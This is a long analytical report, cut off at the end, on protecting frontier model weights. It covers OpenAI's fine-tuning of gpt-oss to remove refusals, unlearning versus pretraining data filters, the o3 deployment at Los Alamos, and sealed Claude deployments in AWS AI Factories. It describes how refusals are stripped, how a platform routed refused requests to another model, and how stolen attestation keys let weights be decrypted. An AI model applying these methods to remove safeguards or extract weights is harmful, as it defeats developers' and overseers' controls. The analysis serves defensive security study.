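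In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computation, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. At the rental price above, that budget is of the same order as the cost of the model's original training run, and far larger than that of a hobbyist's hundred-dollar project.

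The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then made two specialised versions, training one further in biology and web search and the other on hacking puzzles. They trained both with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

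OpenAI compared the results with four other models. One was its own o3, a strong closed model that it had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model. The other three, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, were open-weight models from Chinese developers, which anyone could already download.

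The biology version did well on written questions but less well on tests of laboratory work:

| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below | about level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | below | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
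| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |

The experts' scores are of two kinds. The 80% is the score for the answers most experts chose. An expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%, which every model beat. For the two protocol tests, the figure is the 80th-percentile expert's score.

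The published version of gpt-oss scored about zero on the written questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to its greater ability. The fine-tuned model remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training for this skill.

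SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. o3's lead was therefore small and did not appear on every test.

### Hacking, with many attempts

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

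Wallace and colleagues also built five small simulated networks, in which a model had to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the attacks without hints. The researchers expected that a human professional could complete all five.

Fine-tuning helped less with hacking than with biology. The original model had never refused any of the hacking tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Web access did not help much either, since the model did not try to search in 74% of cases. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks, and a little more training on hacking did not fix these weaknesses.

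An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the percentage of professional challenges that the model would solve at least once in k attempts with the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes α smaller and each further attempt less useful. They calculated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75%.

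Someone looking for flaws in a program can test a private copy as often as they like, whereas hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner. If they use a hosted model for this, the provider might notice them or limit their requests, but if they hold the weights, they only have to pay for the processor time.

### The decision to publish

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after fine-tuning. The researchers also judged that the release would add little to what people could already do with open models. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

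Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the other open models for misuse, so their comparison underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. They also acknowledge limitations that could have made gpt-oss look too safe: the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

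METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including extra checks on the protocol test. METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know that the model scored below o3 and below experts on some tests, but can't check how close it came to the thresholds.

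METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it did not change its conclusions. METR's review did not consider groups with more resources than OpenAI had assumed attackers would have. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for honest purposes and publish the result, giving everyone else a better starting point.

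These limits weaken the claim that the study measured the worst case, but the study was still unusually thorough. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse before release.

### From gpt-oss to the closed models of 2026

The finding about refusals probably carries over to stronger models. Developers use similar kinds of training to make closed models refuse requests, and nothing in the study suggests that refusals are harder to remove from more capable models. A developer should therefore assume that someone who has the weights can produce a version that complies with nearly every request and is just as capable.

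The finding that the retrained model was still not very dangerous is specific to gpt-oss. A few weeks before releasing it, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by November 2025, three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Models like these may already have that ability, so an attacker might need only the inexpensive part of OpenAI's experiment, which is removing the refusals.

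Models' hacking ability has changed even more. In 2025 neither o3 nor gpt-oss could complete a simple attack without hints, but by April 2026 Mozilla was using Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in Firefox. Finding flaws is a different task from carrying out a whole attack, but gpt-oss's scores are still a poor guide to what a model like Mythos can do.

OpenAI's argument about existing open models is also harder to make for a closed model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, people could already download models of similar ability, but a leading closed model has no downloadable equivalent until open models catch up. Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 already outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks, though it concedes that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall.

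Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this argument alone. If each developer's release adds only a little to what is already available, a series of them could lead to highly dangerous open models without any single one looking decisive.

It is less clear how much new ability an attacker could add to a 2026 model. Fine-tuning gpt-oss added some ability in biology and hardly any in hacking. OpenAI attributed the small gain in hacking to how thoroughly it had already trained the model, and that explanation may also apply to the latest closed models. But nobody has published a comparable test on one of them, so a developer would have to run its own before entrusting the weights to anyone.

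### Can weights resist retraining?

Most efforts to make dangerous abilities harder to recover have focused on finished models. They use "unlearning" methods, which are meant to suppress particular knowledge. The inventors often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred training steps (updates of the weights) when other researchers attack them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

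O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out of the model from the beginning. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after screening the text for material related to biological threats:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as the names of pathogens. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. In the stricter version of the filter, the researchers removed all the remaining documents. In the milder version, for the last part of the training text, a small language model read these documents and rejected only those it judged hazardous.

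The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but knew much less about the biology in question. The researchers measured this knowledge with harmless questions on related topics, so they did not have to test for actual weapons knowledge.

They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the other protections. A customer who adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove those protections by accident.

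But the filtered models could still answer hazardous questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a method that suppresses knowledge after training reduced this ability, but none of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An attacker with the right documents could therefore get round the filter, though they would need the model's help less.

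The models were also small and had not learned to hold a conversation. They were weaker than other open models of their size, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the original biology questions correctly. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on that test, so the researchers mostly relied on stricter versions of it. It isn't known whether filtering would work as well on a model that is far larger and better at reasoning from what it does know.

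OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same reduction in biology text. OpenAI's filter was probably less strict than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though Casper and colleagues point out that developers rarely publish enough detail for a proper comparison.

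Training for 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle either. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run more, and Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get. The dataset they used for their attacks, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would stop many attackers. It would probably not stop a government that employs its own biologists.

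Filtering could still be useful to a developer that entrusts weights to others. A bank has little need for virology, so the developer could give it a model that never learned any. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to users they trust. The developer would have to decide to filter before the expensive part of training, and train a separate model for customers who need the biology. Filtering is also much less promising as a safeguard against hacking, because the programming skill the bank values in a model is closely related to the skill of breaking into software.

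### Altered models and altered software

Modifying a program usually requires understanding it. A thief who wanted to add a backdoor to F5's source code would have to find a suitable place for it, write code compatible with the rest, and build a working product. Someone who holds a model's weights can instead supply examples of the behaviour they want, and the training software calculates which numbers to change.

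Some kinds of misuse still take subject expertise. Wallace and colleagues believe that assembling some of their biology data required more knowledge than a novice would have. Improving a model's dangerous abilities may require an understanding of biology or hacking, but getting it to stop refusing takes much less knowledge.

Vendors can also use digital signatures to defend against altered software. A thief could build an altered version of BIG-IP from the stolen source code, but customers' devices could refuse to install it because it would lack F5's signature.

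Signatures can do the same for weights. If a developer signs the hash of its model, a bank can check that nobody inserted a backdoor in transit. This works because the bank wants the original and will reject any other version. Someone who has removed the model's refusals wants to run the altered version, and can skip a signature check as easily as a licence check.

F5's signatures would not stop a thief from running an altered BIG-IP in a private laboratory either. But a tampered network device is dangerous mainly inside someone else's network, and signatures help keep it out. An altered model can do harm from the holder's own machine, so the victim has no chance to check its signature.

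A signature can restrict what a machine's owner runs on it only if the hardware enforces it, as a games console does when it refuses to run unapproved games. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar approach for AI called hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure processors. They expect it to be useful in niche applications at best, partly because the specialised hardware would be a barrier for many users. Hardware locking would also have to prevent the holder from extracting a plain copy of the weights.

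## Weights run by a government customer: OpenAI models at Los Alamos

In 2025 OpenAI placed one of its closed models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a New Mexico lab that designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the United States. The laboratory has good reasons to follow the rules, but its computers have no connection to the internet, so OpenAI cannot run its usual safeguards from its own servers.

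### From the agreement to the briefcases

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers there would share the machine with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the country's other two nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network.

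In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The article, by the journalist Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026, is the only detailed account of the delivery. Staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, was surprised by how quickly they came to depend on it.

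On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, which would mean scientists used o3 for about three months on a less restricted network. Since the move, work on Venado has included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The move also interrupted several other research projects. The laboratory planned to start two more supercomputers in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret work, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's models will run on either.

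Much less is public about what happened to the weights once they were out of the briefcases. In their announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory did not say:

- whether Venado stores the weights as ordinary files or in encrypted form, and who has administrator rights over them
- whether the laboratory may fine-tune the model
- who keeps usage logs, and whether anyone at OpenAI can read them
- which filters run around the model, and how OpenAI delivers updates
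- what happens to the weights when the agreement ends.

Nor is it clear whether the laboratory has replaced o3 with a newer model.

The question about fine-tuning matters because the laboratory has plenty of computing power. Venado contains 2,560 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100s OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. That training took 2.1 million chip-hours, so Venado could in principle repeat it in about five weeks. If the laboratory holds a plain copy of o3, only its agreement with OpenAI and its own rules prevent it from retraining the model.

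### Safeguards that depend on seeing the traffic

A developer can learn a great deal by watching its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons. In one, a classifier (a program that screens requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed work at a military research institute to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system.

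Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and when Claude refused a request, it could send that request to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other developers and government authorities. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, since the same research could help develop vaccines. Anthropic could make these connections only because the traffic passed through its systems, and even then the platform hid some of the content by using a service that keeps no record of conversations.

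On a closed network, the laboratory would have to do this work. It can keep usage logs, and operators of classified systems normally record what each user does. Logs matter because people can divide suspicious work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic found that a group developing guided weapons in Yemen had spread its work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose. The laboratory could connect such pieces if they came from its own staff, but it could not compare them with other customers' activity. OpenAI could make that comparison if it had the logs, but questions about nuclear weapons are secret. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from researchers with security clearances. Such a review covers what staff plan to do, which may differ from what they later type.

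Detecting misuse also takes judgement. One customer of a Claude reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifier did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad in such work and that a developer needs to know who the user and the institution are. Los Alamos knows both, and its scientists may understand a technical request better than a company's reviewers do. But someone would still have to tell them about new methods of misuse seen elsewhere.

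Banning a user may work better at the laboratory than on a public service, because a laboratory employee has one government-checked identity and cannot simply register again. By contrast, the operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days and later used subscriptions in new names. But a ban is useful only if whoever controls the accounts wants to impose it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban interrupted his design work but did not affect the platform, which ran on local models.

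OpenAI could send filter updates by courier, as it sent the weights. This would be slower than changing a filter on its own servers, and the customer would have to agree to install the update. The customer may have good reasons to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to adapt the service. A laboratory that studies biological threats could have the same problem. If the laboratory controls the filters, it can fix this without asking the developer, but it can also switch off a filter that the developer considers essential.

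Replacing a faulty model takes longer too. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. On a classified network, somebody must first notice the fault and describe it to the developer without revealing secrets. The developer must then deliver a replacement, which the customer will probably want to test. Testing may keep out a bad model, but it delays the fix when the replacement is good. The laboratory does have good reason to install the replacement.

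The laboratory could therefore take over all five tasks for its own staff, and do some of them better than OpenAI. But the laboratory would be a poor judge of its own conduct. If its managers or the government used the model in a way OpenAI forbids, the people reading the logs would work for the organisation breaking the rules.

The danger with o3 was probably limited, because OpenAI had rated the model below High in biology. The same arrangement would carry more risk with a newer model. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models.

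### Source code never came with supervision

Microsoft lost none of these safeguards when it let governments read Windows code. It might check a licence or receive a crash report, but it did not read what officials wrote in Word or ban ministries over it. Its program's rules restricted who could view the code and how they could use it.

If a developer borrowed these rules for a closed laboratory, they would cover copying and access sensibly, but not who watches for misuse, how quickly a new filter must be installed, or what the customer must report. Code-sharing agreements cover little of this because the vendors did not supervise use in real time, so there was no supervision to replace.

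### Guards, fences and a second copy

Los Alamos may well be a safer place for weights than OpenAI's own offices. It has armed guards, vetted staff and computers cut off from the internet, and removing classified material without authorization is a crime. A technology company, by contrast, has to keep its service online and let many engineers work with its models. The intruders at F5 reportedly got in through software exposed to the internet, and they could not have entered an isolated network that way.

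This is a strong argument for choosing Los Alamos over an ordinary corporate customer. But OpenAI still has its own copies of o3, so the laboratory's copy is an additional target. If p is the chance that thieves get the weights from OpenAI in a given year and q the chance that they get them from the laboratory, the chance of at least one theft, assuming the two are independent, is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

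With invented figures of 5% for OpenAI and 1% for the laboratory, the total risk is 5.95%. The total rises even though the laboratory's risk is a fifth of OpenAI's. It would fall only if the laboratory's involvement led OpenAI to improve its own security, for instance through advice from government experts.

Clearances do not prevent every theft by insiders either. In 2006, police investigating drugs at a home in Los Alamos found classified documents that a contractor's employee had taken from the laboratory. Still, physical security addresses a real danger, since the Mistral and LLaMA leaks both probably came from approved recipients under far fewer restrictions. Physical security does not prevent misuse by the institution itself, because the guards work for it.

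### Restrictions that rest on a contract

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, tested how far a developer can restrict a government customer by contract. The department had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these terms "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once it was in use. A monitor in Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

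In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

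The department argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge's finding that Anthropic had no access to deployed models helped the company's case. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The fear of hidden behaviour had some basis, since no known test can rule out every backdoor in a model, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

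Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the ruling and that Anthropic was still contesting a separate designation in Washington. In May, the judges in that case had sounded doubtful about Anthropic's challenge, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The contract terms had some effect. The department spent months trying to remove them, and Anthropic could refuse to sign new terms. A developer in this position can also withhold its next model, which matters to a customer that does not want to fall behind, but this gave Anthropic limited leverage because the department could turn to other suppliers. Anthropic also could not have seen from its own systems whether the department was obeying the restrictions, and it could not stop the department from using Claude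 during the dispute.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. OpenAI argues that this lets it check whether the department respects its limits, whereas other developers have relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo. Both companies were defending their own decisions, and neither view has had an independent public test.

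OpenAI's argument for running the models in the cloud raises doubts about the arrangement at Los Alamos. If OpenAI ended the Pentagon agreement, it could stop operating the filters, withdraw its staff, and presumably cut off the service. On Venado, unless the weights have some undisclosed technical lock, OpenAI would have to ask the laboratory to delete them and trust that it had. To keep more control on a customer's premises, a developer would need to have the vendor operate the machines, or seal the weights inside hardware that the customer cannot open.

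## Weights sealed in a customer's building: Claude in AWS AI Factories

When AWS installs Claude in a customer's data centre under the offer of 2 December 2026, it tries to seal the weights inside the machines. If the seal holds, a bank can use Claude without having a copy of the weights that somebody could carry away.

### Who controls what

AWS supplies the machines, which contain Nvidia processors or Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, wrote that customers provide the hardware. The difference matters because a machine's owner has a stronger claim to open it. By Amazon's account, the parties divide control roughly like this:

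| What | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The building, its power and its guards | The customer |
| The machines, their system software and repairs | AWS, whose staff alone may operate them |
| Which accounts may use the model | The customer |
| Prompts and answers | The customer; AWS and Anthropic are not supposed to be able to read them |
| Security requirements for hosting Claude | Anthropic sets them and AWS carries them out |

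AI Factories stay connected to Amazon, although AWS has described them as "physically isolated". According to an AWS FAQ written before the Claude offer, each one connects over Amazon's network to a parent Region, a group of Amazon's data centres, and customers reach it through that Region's web console and endpoints. Prompts and answers can stay in the building unless the customer chooses to use services in the Region as well.

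The link gives Amazon a kind of control that OpenAI does not seem to have at Los Alamos. Amazon can use it to deliver a new filter or a corrected model, notice when a machine goes offline, and presumably end the service when a contract ends. The FAQ does not specify how long a model would keep working if somebody cut the link.

There may have been no customers running Claude this way when the companies announced it. Amazon named the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras as organisations "looking to" do so, and Infobae reported that Petrobras was still weighing the technical and economic case. AWS needs three to six months to install an AI Factory once the data centre is ready. The public record so far therefore covers only the design, not how it works in practice.

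OpenAI's models can also run in AI Factories, according to Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026). A day before the Claude offer, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was expanding its work with AWS, including new models on Amazon Bedrock, the service AI Factories use to supply models.

### What "zero operator access" covers

Amazon's main security claim is that Nitro v7, the latest version of its security technology, provides "Zero Operator Access" to the processors. Nitro is a set of chips and software that separates the programs on a machine from the people who manage it. Ali Saidi, an AWS engineer, describes Nitro as having zero operator access "to customer data" (Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). AWS says its staff have no way to log in to the host machines or read their memory.

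This promise protects a bank from Amazon, but Anthropic needs its weights protected from the bank. AWS has said less about that. In 2024 it set a goal of letting customers isolate AI data "from themselves" (AWSInsider, 2024). In a blog post, AWS defined secure AI infrastructure as giving no unauthorised person access to model weights, whether that person works for the operator or the customer.

A company that runs its own model in Amazon's data centres could use this kind of isolation to keep the weights from its own employees. In an AI Factory, the customer owns neither the weights nor, it seems, the machines, but it controls who enters the room. AWS makes customers responsible for the physical security of Outposts, an older product also installed in customers' buildings. If the same is true of AI Factories, Akbank's guards would protect Claude's weights from outsiders but not from Akbank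 itself.

AWS is more specific about Mantle, the software that runs models on Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that signed evidence shows which software is running in the parts that handle weights. It also says that nobody at AWS, the customer or the model's developer can gain access, but this assurance again concerns customer data.

Amazon said Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to the arrangement, according to UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*. Anthropic presumably saw more of the design than the public has, since neither company appears to have published the security requirements. Amazon also has its own reason to guard the weights, because it expects to hold a 14.7% stake once Anthropic goes public, according to Clubic.

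Independent tests would be better evidence than either company's confidence. Speaking of cloud providers generally, Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that if one company supplies both the infrastructure and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work. AWS points out that the security firm NCC Group validated Nitro's design. But NCC Group published its review in 2023, before Nitro v7 existed, and examined whether Amazon's staff could reach customers' data, not whether a customer could get at weights by opening the machine.

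### From encrypted file to running model

Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data and programs encrypted or isolated from whoever operates the machine. A developer can use it to deliver weights in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key K and sends the encrypted file to the customer's building. A thief can do nothing with this file without K.
2. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a hash of each piece of software before it runs and adds it to a running record, m ← H(m ‖ H(software)). H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values together. If anybody changes one piece of software, the final m is different.
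3. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report containing m, the public key and a random number that the developer's key service has just sent. This step is called attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares m with a list of approved values. If everything matches, it encrypts K with the machine's public key and sends it back.
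5. The machine recovers K with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the protected hardware. The approved program runs the model and releases only the answers.

Nobody ever has to give K to the customer. If the machine must request K each time it restarts, the developer can also refuse the next request.

AWS offers attestation to prove that only trusted software, drivers and start-up processes are running. In a 2025 talk summarised in *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, AWS engineers presented a version for machines with AI processors, which they linked to Amazon's service for storing and releasing keys. Amazon therefore sells every part needed for these five steps, but its statements do not establish that Claude's weights reach an AI Factory in exactly this way.

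Attestation can establish which software is running but, like the binary checks at Banbury, it cannot establish that the software is free of flaws. If the approved program had a fault that let a user read its memory, m would still match.

The problem is harder when the customer operates the machines itself. The security company Opaque has proposed a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, in which a file accompanying the weights lists the conditions for releasing the key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes how changing a single measurement changes the decision about whether to release the key. The standard is at an early stage. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

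### Running without reading

Vendors usually share source code only for reading, whereas a sealed installation lets customers run the weights but not inspect them. In both cases, the vendor withholds something the other party mostly doesn't need. The officials who read Windows source code generally had a working copy of Windows already, and a bank running a model has no use for the numbers that make up its weights.

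The bank cannot inspect the model it is running and can only ask it questions, like the team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game. By contrast, a reading room lets people study source code closely, but they cannot be sure it matches the product.

Inspectors could in principle test the weights while they stay sealed. The developer would approve a second program that loads the weights, runs an agreed set of tests and releases only the results. An inspector could use attestation to check that this program had produced them. But agreeing on the tests would take a lot of trust and negotiation, and an inspector who found something odd could not look further until the developer approved another program.

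### Gemini without a connection

Google has gone further than Amazon in isolating the machines from outside networks. In August 2025 it made its closed model Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which needs no connection to Google or the internet, so customers such as defence ministries can run it on secret networks. Google said that confidential computing from Intel and Nvidia would keep prompts encrypted even during processing. Such hardware can also protect a developer's weights from a customer, although Google, like Amazon, talked mainly about protecting the customer's data.

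Without an outside connection, the developer can't decide on each request for a key. The service that checks attestation reports has to be in the customer's building, or somebody has to bring the keys. A developer could issue keys that expire after three months, for example, which would eventually stop a model it wanted to withdraw. But the customer might not accept this. One of the US Department of Defense's arguments against Anthropic was that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, and a key that expired during one would have the same effect.

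Amazon's link avoids this difficulty, but it makes the customer depend on Amazon's network and adds a connection to defend. A bank that already uses Amazon's cloud will probably accept that, but a nuclear weapons laboratory probably won't. The developer may therefore find it hardest to withdraw copies from the customers with the most secret work.

### Attacks by whoever has the machine

Copy protection for films is in some ways a better precedent for sealed weights than source code is. Film studios encrypted DVDs, but every DVD player had to contain a key to play them. In 1999 programmers worked out how to decrypt the discs, partly by studying a software player whose key was poorly hidden, and anyone could then copy almost any DVD. A sealed model presents the same problem, because the machine running it must decrypt the weights internally.

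Much of confidential computing was developed for cloud data centres, where customers worry about a dishonest administrator or another customer's software. The guards at such a data centre work for the cloud company and keep out people with tools. Researchers who assumed that an attacker did have tools, and time alone with the machine, got past the protection in several ways in 2025:

- **Battering RAM**, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a circuit board costing about 50 dollars, placed between the processor and its memory. It defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors that used an older type of memory, DDR4.
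- **WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded traffic to the same type of memory and recovered the key that an Intel processor used to sign attestation reports.
- **TEE.fail**, by researchers from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix, did this with DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited repetition in encrypted memory traffic. The processors encrypted everything they wrote to memory, but if they wrote the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version was identical both times. Someone recording the traffic could recognise these repetitions and use them to work out secrets, including signing keys, without breaking the encryption itself.

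A stolen signing key undermines the third of the five steps. The attacker can sign a false report that an ordinary computer is a protected machine running approved software. The key service finds the signature valid and sends K. The attacker can then decrypt the weights on an unprotected computer.

This also gets around a security advantage of AI processors. Most of their memory is in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to attach a probe than on an ordinary memory module. TEE.fail showed that, without probing this memory, an attacker with stolen keys could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's protected processors and run AI programs outside the protection.

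These attacks required physical access and control of the machine's system software. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That answer is reasonable for a company renting a machine in a guarded cloud data centre, but it is of little help to a developer whose model is in the building of the party it distrusts.

An AI Factory should be harder to attack than the machines in these experiments. The customer does not have administrator rights, and AWS might notice if somebody switched a machine off to fit a device. AWS could then withhold K until its own staff had examined the machine, and it could refuse reports from any machine it had not installed. AWS also has far fewer machines to protect than the film studios had, and it knows where each one is.

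None of the three attacks targeted Nitro v7, which Amazon introduced a year later, so they do not show that it is breakable. Nitro might keep its signing keys where a memory probe can't reach them. But Amazon's published assurances are mostly about software and staff. Saidi describes how AWS used formal verification (mathematical proof) to check the software that separates programs on a shared machine. Such a proof does not cover a device that someone attaches to the hardware.

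The most difficult customer would be a government. AWS promotes AI Factories for national AI programmes. A government can order guards to keep Amazon's staff out, or take the machines under its own laws. Amazon could then refuse to release more keys, but a machine already running would still have K and the decrypted weights inside it, and the government's engineers could spend months trying to extract them.

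### A seal made only of mathematics

Some researchers have looked for ways to protect weights on ordinary computers. In TaylorMLP, a scheme published in 2024, the developer replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series. Such a series approximates a function f near a chosen point a:

f(x) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + f″(a)(x − a)²/2 + …

A customer can calculate answers from the coefficients, though more slowly than from the weights. The inventors meant to prevent the customer from recovering the weights or fine-tuning the model.

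*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* describes weaknesses in TaylorMLP that allow an attacker to extract the weights, so the scheme failed to meet its goals. The paper also criticises such schemes in general for offering only informal assurances of security, and proposes exact definitions for testing them.

Coefficients can reveal the weights they were computed from. Suppose the secret weights are v and w, the function is f(x) = v·e^(wx), and a is 0. The first two coefficients are then v and vw. If the developer publishes them as 3 and 1.5, v is 3, and dividing the second number by the first gives w = 0.5. TaylorMLP is far more complicated, but its users also receive numbers that depend on the weights and can study those numbers for as long as they like, whereas an attacker must at least reach a sealed machine to defeat it.

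### How quickly a copy can leave

The size of the weights gives the developer another line of defence. If the only way out is a slow connection, a thief needs a long time, and the developer has a better chance of noticing. The transfer takes

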